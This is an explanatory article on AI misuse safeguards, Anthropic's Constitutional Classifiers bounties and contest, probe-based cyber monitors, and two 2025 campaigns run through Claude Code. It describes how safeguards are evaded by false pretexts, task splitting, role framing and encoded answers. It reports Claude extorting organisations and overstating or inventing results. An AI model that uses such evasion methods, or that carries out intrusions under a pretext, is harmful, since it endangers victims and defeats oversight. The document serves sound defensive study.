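# Why safeguards against misuse of AI models are bypassed, and what developers learn from documented abuse

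## How misuse protections on a deployed model work

Misusing an AI model means using it for something its developer forbids, such as breaking into computers, defrauding people or designing weapons. The companies behind the best-known models, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Google (Gemini), publish rules against such uses. They enforce these rules with safeguards, which are measures to prevent, detect or stop forbidden use. Attackers still get help from the models, and the companies have published accounts of criminals and suspected state spies using a model in real operations.

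No safeguard is reliable alone, so developers combine several and expect each to catch some of what the others miss. Anthropic uses the security term "defense in depth" for its own combination of safeguards in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its most capable models.

A hypothetical request shows where these protections can fail. A user gives the address of a company's server to a coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs over many steps with little supervision) and asks it to find weaknesses in the server. The user then asks for a program that proves one of the weaknesses is real, and says the company has hired them to do this work.

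### The rules and the model's own refusal

The request falls first under a usage policy, the developer's published rules on what people may not do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's authorization, but exempts testing on systems that the user owns, operates, or has permission to test. The invented request therefore complies only if the user is honest, which can't be determined from its wording. The policy can't stop misuse by itself, but it defines what the later layers should enforce and gives the company grounds to close an account.

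The next safeguard is the model itself, which developers train to refuse what the policy forbids. For a coding agent, this training has to cover actions as well as answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes practice environments modeled on real cybersecurity sessions, where the model learns to avoid harmful steps.

When a model decides whether to refuse a request, it can use everything in the conversation, including files it has opened and the output of commands it has run. It normally doesn't know who pays for the account, what the same person asked in yesterday's session, or whether a company really hired the user. The user's story may be a pretext, a false account of who is asking or why the work is allowed. The user may also try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its training should have ruled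 out. *Jailbroken* (2023) traced jailbreaks to two causes. Developers train a model to be both helpful and cautious, so an attacker can set one aim against the other. The model's caution also generalizes less widely than its abilities do.

Refusals have since become much firmer. OpenAI ran a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, written by attacking models, against its own models with the other safeguards switched off. GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 57% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 59% and GPT-6 Astra 91.5%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage because OpenAI had aimed the attacks at its older models, though half of the attacks came from an attacking model that wasn't used in Astra's training. A refusal rate per prompt is also a poor measure of how well a model resists someone who keeps trying. OpenAI has a harsher test for that, in which the attacker gets a budget of attempts and adjusts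 after each answer. The model passes only if it withholds unsafe help every time.

### Classifiers and probes

If the model accepts a user's cover story and starts work, its input and output are still checked by classifiers, separate models that score text for forbidden content and can flag or block it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company can run several classifiers at once, each tuned to one kind of harm. When one detects a violation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply away from harmful content such as working malware. In 2025, it stopped the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

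OpenAI checks conversations with GPT-6 Astra in two tiers. A fast classifier detects only whether a message touches on the restricted parts of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Flagged messages go to a second model, which assigns the reply to a threat category and blocks it if it is high-risk.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds probes, which it calls activation classifiers. These small detectors monitor a model's internal activity instead of its text, so they can react before the model writes a harmful sentence. If the activity resembles the pattern that comes before harmful output, the system pauses the reply partway through while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it resume. OpenAI has to train and tune the probes separately for each model because the patterns differ between models.

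Attackers can jailbreak classifiers too, and Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways to do it. But the invented request shows a weakness that doesn't depend on clever prompting. A classifier can establish that the request concerns an attack on a server, but not whether the server's owner agreed to it, because that information is in neither the text nor the model's internal activity.

Users may also evade filters by task splitting, which means dividing a forbidden job into parts that each look harmless. A user might ask how a certain login system works in one session, ask for help with a failing script in another, and ask for a large pile of files to be sorted in a third. A filter that scores each exchange separately may find nothing to catch. OpenAI plans for this threat and notes that a user can spread the steps over sessions, accounts, products and tools.

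### Accounts, investigators and bans

Developers counter task splitting by monitoring whole accounts over time. Anthropic uses a method called hierarchical summarization, in which software condenses individual interactions into summaries, then analyzes the summaries together for patterns that only show in aggregate. OpenAI sends an account that crosses a risk threshold to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a person. The company may act on a series of requests that it would have allowed individually, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) into a longer attack. An account's record can also make the earlier layers stricter. OpenAI switches Astra to a stricter setting for accounts it rates as higher risk, and the model then refuses most of the ambiguous security work it would otherwise do.

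This layer works with a delay, so the model may have given much of the help before a pattern emerges. It also needs records. Anthropic's program for loosening the filters for verified security professionals requires data retention so that the company can monitor misuse, although some organizations are exempt (*Cyber Verification Program*). Accounts also don't always correspond to individual people. One attacker can hold many accounts, while a business that builds a product on a model may have thousands of users behind a single account. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that it can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

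Human investigators can trace abuse across accounts. Their work, called threat intelligence, is the study of who is behind abuse, how they operate and how to recognize them again. Anthropic's team compares suspicious activity with ordinary usage, checks internal records against industry reports and public code, and follows hacker forums and messaging platforms. From such sources, an investigator may learn that the server in the invented request belongs to a company that has just reported a break-in, information no filter could have had. Investigators still see little beyond their company's own records and what others disclose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers combine models with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different stages of one operation.

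If the investigators conclude that the user lied, the company can act on the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows it to warn the user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or terminate the account. OpenAI has a similar range of options and calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where defenders and attackers do much the same things. A ban doesn't stop the person from looking for another way in or retrieve anything the model has already produced. Anthropic's rules forbid getting round a ban with a new or borrowed account, but enforcing that rule also depends on someone noticing the violation.

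Besides banning accounts, Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it judges this appropriate, so another company can look for the same group among its own customers. In June 2026, as the US government lifted export controls it had briefly placed on Fable 5, Anthropic committed to notifying officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Findings can also change the policy, where the chain of protections begins. Anthropic (2025) added the policy's section on attacks against computers and networks after describing the risks in its first report on misuse, in March of that year.

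### Who owns the server

Many cybersecurity requests are dual-use, meaning they are as useful to attackers as to defenders. Firms hire penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do, and the testers need the same reconnaissance and exploits as the criminals. In a 2026 post on Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic says the difference is context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" OpenAI uses nearly the same distinction on its help page for verified security users, where misuse includes dual-use activity with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or beyond what the authorization covers.

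A model cannot verify from a conversation whether a user has permission to run a security test. It may be able to look up who registered an internet address, but the registration does not show who authorized the test. If it requires a contract, the user can paste in a forged one. Requiring more documents mostly shows attackers what to forge, and it also annoys honest testers.

Anthropic tries to make the problem manageable by sorting cyber requests according to how much they favor the attacker. Its classifiers for Fable 5 distinguish four categories:

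| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of physical processes | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until the company can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a precaution |
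| Benign use | Secure coding, log analysis, patching | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques in the top row, such as evading security software, but it blocks them because they do so much harm in real attacks. The invented request belongs in the second row, where the honest tester and the burglar get the same answer.

Some content, such as a working recipe for a biological weapon, is dangerous no matter who asks for it or why. Anthropic's ban on designing such weapons has no exemption like the one for authorized security testing. A filter can identify this kind of content from the text alone, without information about the user. Anthropic built classifiers to block a narrow class of harmful information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

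Cybersecurity differs less from biology in general than from weapon recipes, because biology is also dual use. The main difference is how much legitimate use a developer will block to avoid missing a harmful request. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate researchers, because it thought misuse of such a model in biology could be catastrophic. A company could block cybersecurity queries just as broadly, but this would also block a great deal of everyday programming and defensive work.

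### Why most alarms are false

Even a classifier that recognizes malicious sessions well can raise mostly false alarms when those sessions are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and that the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000. It would raise 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. It would also miss 50 malicious sessions.

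In general, if a fraction *p* of sessions is malicious, the classifier catches a fraction *s* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When very few sessions are malicious, the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct depends mostly on its false positive rate, the percentage of lawful uses it wrongly blocks or flags. If 1,000 out of a million sessions were malicious and a classifier caught them all, a false positive rate of 1% would mean that only about 9% of its alarms were correct. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would raise the share to about half.

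If the developer blocked on every alarm, it would interrupt ten lawful sessions for each malicious one it stopped. If it flagged those sessions instead, most of the lawful users would notice nothing, but reviewers would have to check the alarms. This is why developers flag and investigate much of what they could block. Attackers can also learn immediately from a block what the safeguards catch. OpenAI gives its hired testers feedback on blocking decisions because it helps them find weak points, and there is no reason to think attackers learn less from the blocks they can see.

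A slower second check can reduce how many of the 10,940 flagged sessions people have to read. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true alarms and clears 95% of the false ones. About 900 true alarms and 500 false ones remain, so nearly two in three are real, but about 48 more attackers are missed. Second-tier checks and account-level summaries are both useful because they narrow the set in this way. This calculation holds only if the second check's errors are independent of the first's, which may not be true in cybersecurity. A professional penetration tester can set off the same alarm every working day, for the same reason an attacker does, whereas if false alarms were random, only one lawful user in a million would set off three in a row. More evidence of the same kind will not distinguish the tester from the attacker, so someone has to find out who the user is.

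Anthropic has moved toward blocking requests to its most capable models. It deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to trigger even on requests that are probably harmless, and called this extra coverage a "safety margin". Blocked requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. When researchers at Amazon found a way past the classifiers, Anthropic trained a new one that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic again chose a wide margin for the later Fable 5.1, but with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. OpenAI similarly warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026), before releasing its own model, that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

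### Threat reports

Most of what the public knows about how these layers fail comes from threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they found and stopped. The reports cover who seems to have been behind the misuse, what they used the model for, and what the company did. OpenAI had been publishing them for two years by February 2026. Anthropic issued reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. It labels the groups it finds with GTG numbers, short for Generative Threat Group. Google publishes through its Threat Intelligence Group, whose investigators also track attackers who do not use Google's models.

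Developers choose which misuse cases to publish, and they tend to pick novel ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents its cases as the most notable and novel to date. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* leads with an attack that used a previously unknown software flaw, the first the company had identified in which it believes attackers developed the exploit with AI. Routine fraud that a classifier blocks on the first message will rarely be included, so readers can't work out from these reports how common misuse is or what share of attempts the safeguards stop.

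The reports also include only misuse that somebody detected, so they overrepresent safeguard failures that a later layer caught. Anthropic reports that none of the misuse in its September 2026 report involved Claude Fable or the closely related Mythos models, except for one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, and it credits these models' safeguards with greatly reducing harmful cyber use. That may well be right, but Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, went offline three days later and returned on July 1, so attackers had access to it for only about two of the nine months that the report covers.

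## A public contest to break a set of filters

Staged attacks show how often a safeguard holds better than threat reports do, because the organizers can record every attempt. The most complete published numbers of this kind are for Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic built to block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the design and the first tests. A public contest followed in February 2025, and Anthropic published a redesigned system in January 2026.

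Sharma and colleagues set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. They reasoned that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. One leaked answer would help such a person little, while a method that works reliably would in effect remove the model's safeguards.

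### From written rules to filters

The design starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sort content into forbidden and allowed categories. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. The allowed categories keep the filters from flagging all chemistry.

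A language model without refusal training then writes and answers questions that cover both lists. Software produces more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and contractors supply harmless questions. The developers get a large set of labeled examples without waiting for real misuse, and they can change the rules and generate a new set when a threat changes.

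They train two classifiers on the examples. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier scores, after every token (a word or part of a word), how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more honest users, so a robustness figure means little without the refusal rate at the same threshold.

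### The prototype and the cheaper version

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws. HackerOne, a firm that runs such programs, managed it. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Each tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions while the prototype guarded it, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

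An automated grader compared each answer with one from an unrestricted model and counted it as a success if it had at least half the detail. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it exploited a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. The researchers did not count it against the classifiers, which is fair as a judgment of the classifiers alone, but a real attacker would have kept the answers.

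The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. The team then built a second version on a smaller model, with a much longer list of allowed content and new thresholds, and tested it with automated attacks on chemical-weapons questions. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the filters. The filters increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable among people asking about chemistry.

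The 86% figure doesn't show how often attackers would beat an unfiltered Claude, because the researchers had discarded any attack that failed on a model with no safety training. They also tested a random sample of prompts from the bug bounty on several setups. The model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of these prompts, probably because participants had distorted their questions so much to get past the filters that even a model willing to answer no longer gave the dangerous information. Ordinary Claude gave a harmful answer about 14% of the time, Claude with the input classifier 2%, and Claude with both classifiers 0.5%. The filters cut the success rate by a large factor on both sets of attacks, and that factor is better evidence of how well they work than either starting rate.

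### Seven days in February

People had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the results for the version that needed less computing power came only from automated attacks. From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a demo with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same main title as the paper, reports 339 participants, meaning people who passed at least one level, out of 13,960 users who tried the demo. The participants held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours.

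Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, because the participant who used it had to give the model parts of the answer to pass the last question. The most successful approaches disguised the forbidden subject, or gave the model a role or instructions that made answering seem acceptable. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day and paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

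Anthropic points to two ways the contest was easier than a real attack. Contestants learned from the grader at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a would-be poisoner would have to try the recipe to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness they found. Other differences favored the defense. The contest lasted only a week, and a state program or a determined criminal has longer. The winners reported what they found because they wanted the prize money. Someone who means to use a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, so the developer learns of it only if another layer of defense catches that person.

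The choice of goal drew criticism too. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the original bounty asked for one jailbreak that worked on every question, because a method that worked on some of them would also have shown a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues have a partial answer in a simplified model of weapons-making as a chain of steps. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, which matches their most successful participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all *N* steps is

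0.6^*N*

or about 0.6% for ten steps. That supports their focus on universal jailbreaks where the attacker is a novice who needs every step. It does much less to answer Willison where the attacker is a trained chemist who is stuck on one step, and the independence assumption is generous, since somebody who gets one answer out of a model has learned something about how to get the next.

### What Anthropic rebuilt

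After the contest, Anthropic promised to use what it learned in later versions of the filters. Further attacks on the first-generation filters exposed a weakness in their design. The input classifier checked the question and the output classifier checked the answer, so a harmful exchange could pass both if its harm was clear only when the two were read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer alongside the question as the answer appears.

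This cut the rate of serious flaws by about half but increased the computation the filters needed by 50%. The team offset that increase with a cascade, which has two tiers of checks like OpenAI's. Its first tier uses less computation and looks for jailbreak attempts as well as sensitive topics. It can raise many false alarms because a flagged user gets a second check instead of a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe. As Claude processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a single score. Claude produces the numbers anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation. One odd token could set off a false alarm, so the researchers average the score over 16 tokens in training.

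They also had to solve a problem with the labels. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange usually opens with harmless words. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to distrust innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the error at token *t* the weight

exp(*z*ₜ) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens)

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score at that token. Tokens that already score as harmful then dominate the training, and quiet openings hardly count. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm.

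The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a classifier built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the scores of a probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, so the probe and the classifier are each more likely to catch what the other misses.

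Cunningham and colleagues tested each design in a paid bounty with eight questions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost of the filters (first generation = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
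|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly adds less computing than the early 2025 version. In a post on the new system, Anthropic reports an increase of roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the earlier one.

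The evidence for the gain in robustness comes from far fewer events. Testers of the final system found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the first generation's rate, they would have found between three and four. If the two systems were equally strong, chance alone would produce a result that good about 12% of the time. Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards partway through the series, so the results aren't fully comparable. The final system is probably stronger, but it's hard to say by how much.

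The false-positive rate fell by about a third between the first-generation design and the final system, from 0.073% to 0.05% of production traffic, according to the later paper's own comparison. The two designs in between had slightly lower rates than the final system. Anthropic describes the drop as 87% because it takes the original system's refusal rate to be 0.38%, but that figure was the statistically uncertain increase, in percentage points, from the sample of 5,000 conversations. The refusal rate was already low, and the redesign mainly made the system cheaper to run.

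Participants in the bounty spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The two-stage cascade's own bounty also found none, but expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak therefore mostly shows what paid participants can do in the time they have.

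### How failures become training data

Developers can use a successful attack to improve their defenses. They can describe the technique to a model, have it write many variants, label these as harmful and train the next classifier on them. Sharma and colleagues adjusted their classifiers this way when they noticed weaknesses during development. They also trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code for the answer, because the output classifier would not have recognized the encoded answer as harmful.

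Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for the first stage of their cascade so that it would flag the vast majority of attacks recorded in internal testing. When they compared probes with other classifiers, they used about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose attempts were not in the training data. Otherwise, a classifier could have scored well by learning particular attackers' habits. They warn that relying on synthetic attacks alone carries a similar risk, and conclude that developers also need regular rounds of testing by human attackers.

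Some failures can't be fixed with more examples. The weakness that led to the exchange classifier required a different design, and the bug that leaked 128 tokens required a repair to the software around the classifier. But the disguises that get past filters also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly when asked plainly, but only 32% and 49% under two of the attacks. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

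### The same methods applied to cyber requests

All these results concern a narrow field where the forbidden text is fairly easy to recognize and where Anthropic had invested heavily. To show how much that matters, Xander Davies, who tests models' safeguards, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

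Cybersecurity now gets similar investment, but the results so far are weaker. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose cybersecurity partly because its dual-use requests are so hard to classify. Google has since deployed probes based on their work.

The researchers set the threshold so that a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had reworded to look natural. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model given the same job, missed 21% of the reworded attacks but flagged 14% of the harmless security questions. Sending the probe's uncertain cases,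 about 8% of the total, to the larger model gave a lower overall error than either alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. The researchers say their methods don't do much against attackers who adapt.

In November 2026 Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI reported better figures, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, for a probe that monitors a coding agent throughout a session. They split recorded sessions into short passages and trained the probe on more than a million of them, each labeled harmful or harmless. In the test, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of the benign sessions, many of which involved security work. It flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, but false alarms would still outnumber real ones if attacks are rare. Running the probe slowed the model's output by between 0.6%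 and 4.8% under heavy load, depending on whether the probe had its own processor.

A language model labeled the passages by working through a series of policy questions. The researchers left a passage out of both training and testing when the model couldn't reach a consistent answer. In a dual-use field, those are likely to be the difficult passages, so the 93.1% applies to the clearer cases. A convincing enough pretext could also mislead the labeling model.

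Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had bypassed their model's other protections. The probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 forbidden goals, down from 77. The software that generated the attacks had run without the probe and couldn't adjust to it, so this was a weaker test than Anthropic's contest, where people could keep trying against the live filters.

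In a more demanding test, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks an agent carries out over many steps. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times afterwards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

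Government testers can get much more access than bounty hunters. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off individual protections so that the testers could examine the rest. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, applies a fix and tests again.

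### How bad is a given jailbreak?

The universal jailbreak is a poor measure for cybersecurity, where one working exploit can be enough to do harm. Companies also need a way to judge the many jailbreak claims they receive from outsiders. In June 2026, Anthropic disputed a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to Eduard Kovacs in SecurityWeek, the company said that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

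Anthropic now takes reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, and is drafting a scale to rate their severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic published the draft in mid-2026. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 overall, whatever its other scores.

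Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would rank as serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

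## Two campaigns run through a coding agent in 2025

The tests of filters mostly measured whether people could get forbidden information out of a model. In 2025 Anthropic reported two campaigns in which attackers instead had Claude Code, the company's coding agent, do the work of breaking into networks and stealing data. In the first, a criminal extorted money from at least 17 organizations. In the second, a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state targeted about 30 companies and government agencies. Both attackers got past Claude's refusals by falsely claiming that the work was legitimate security testing, even though Anthropic had discovered the first campaign two or three months before the second.

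### The extortion campaign

In its August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report*, Anthropic labeled the first attacker GTG-2002. The attacker wanted money and apparently worked alone, using Claude Code to scan thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones and then targeting their owners. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic doesn't give the attacker's name or nationality. Its reconstruction of the attacker's instructions includes a request to reply in Russian, but this is weak evidence of where the attacker lives or whom they work for.

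Claude took part in every stage. It found ways into networks, collected passwords, and disguised malicious programs so that security software would miss them. It copied personal, medical and financial records and sorted them by how the attacker could make money from them. Instead of encrypting victims' files, as ransomware gangs usually do, the attacker only threatened to publish what Claude had taken. Claude analyzed the stolen financial data to work out how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes that quoted figures from that data and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and were occasionally higher.

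The human's contribution is less clear. The attacker gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions to consult as it worked, listing preferred methods and priorities. Anthropic says Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to enter a network and which data to take. In August, Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to the security news site OODA Loop. By November, Anthropic was saying that humans had been "very much in the loop" in the same case. Both descriptions can be true if a person directed each stage and Claude carried it out, but the later one makes the second campaign look like a bigger step up from the first.

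The same file contained the pretext, a claim that the user was testing network security under official support contracts. But it also contained instructions to stay hidden, and Claude was asked to put a price on companies' records and write ransom notes, which no company hires a security tester to do. Extortion is never lawful, so a filter could in principle have recognized this part of the work from the text alone. Anthropic doesn't explain why Claude complied.

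Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the campaign. It banned the accounts and gave its partners technical indicators, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that help others recognize the same attacker. It also began work on a classifier for this type of activity and on a second detection method, meant to ensure that its standard enforcement system would catch similar behavior. This suggests the standard system had missed at least some of what GTG-2002 did. The Hacker News (2025) dates the operation to July 2025, while Anthropic later wrote that it had identified the activity in June. On either date, the attacker had reached at least 17 organizations in about a month.

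### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September 2025 and made it public on November 13 in a full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a shorter post of the same title (2025). The attackers, whom Anthropic named GTG-1002, targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

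A month later, Logan Graham gave Congress more detail under oath. Graham heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. He said Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He cited technical evidence from the network the attackers used to hide their location, and a choice of targets that matched known Chinese interests. The operators also kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and stopped for national holidays.

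The group first built a program that ran Claude Code as one of its components. An operator entered a target, and the program assigned tasks to many separate copies of Claude. Some examined the target's systems and reported back. After an operator approved the next step, others broke in through a weakness they had found, collected passwords and tested where those passwords worked. Claude then searched databases and sorted the contents by their intelligence value, and an operator decided what to take. Claude mostly ran free, standard tools that security testers also use.

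Claude also kept written records of each attack, so operators could stop and resume or hand a target to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning an account stops the use of Claude, but it doesn't remove an intruder who already has a working password or a hidden way back in. For victims in that position, Anthropic's warnings probably mattered more than the bans.

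The pretext resembled the one in the extortion case. The operators claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They also gave each copy of Claude only a small technical job and used their own framework to track how the jobs fitted together. Graham added that the group had spread the work over many accounts, with separate copies of the model handling different parts of the attacks on different targets.

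Task splitting can't explain everything Claude did, however. A model asked to rank stolen data by its intelligence value, or to write up a whole intrusion, has much of the context. For those tasks, the group must have relied more on its cover story. Anthropic has not published how often Claude refused, or whether the group ever had to do more than reword a refused request.

### What the 80 to 90% figure measures

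The most quoted number from the campaign is Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but the company has described that work in different ways. The full report gives the figure as a share of "tactical operations", the shorter post as a share of the campaign, and Graham's spoken testimony as a share of the work that people previously had to do. Tactical operations don't include choosing the targets or building the framework. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the whole system and took intensive human labor.

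Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. It also published two examples of how the time was divided. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding a flaw, writing a program to exploit it and getting in, while the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spends five to twenty minutes. The human share of the total time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%. Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions in the campaign against each target organization.

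The figures show how the work was divided between Claude and people, but a human was still necessary because Claude couldn't begin exploiting a flaw until someone approved it. Graham's preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team may be more useful, since it describes a saving in labor and still includes the operator. Klein similarly told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

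Some of Claude's work was also worthless, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made results up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every claimed success, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An estimate based on activity includes the time Claude spent producing false reports, so Claude's share of the useful work may have been lower than its share of the total. The errors slowed the attackers down, but developers can't rely on them as a safeguard, because the same errors annoy paying customers and developers are trying to remove them.

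### Two weeks to an alarm and ten days to map the accounts

Anthropic has said more about how it caught GTG-1002 than about how it caught the extortionist. Its automated systems include classifiers for cyber activity and YARA rules, which are patterns that security teams write to spot known malicious material. One of these systems raised an alarm, and people began to investigate at once. Graham said this happened within two weeks of the first attack activity that Anthropic could confirm. According to the full report, the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

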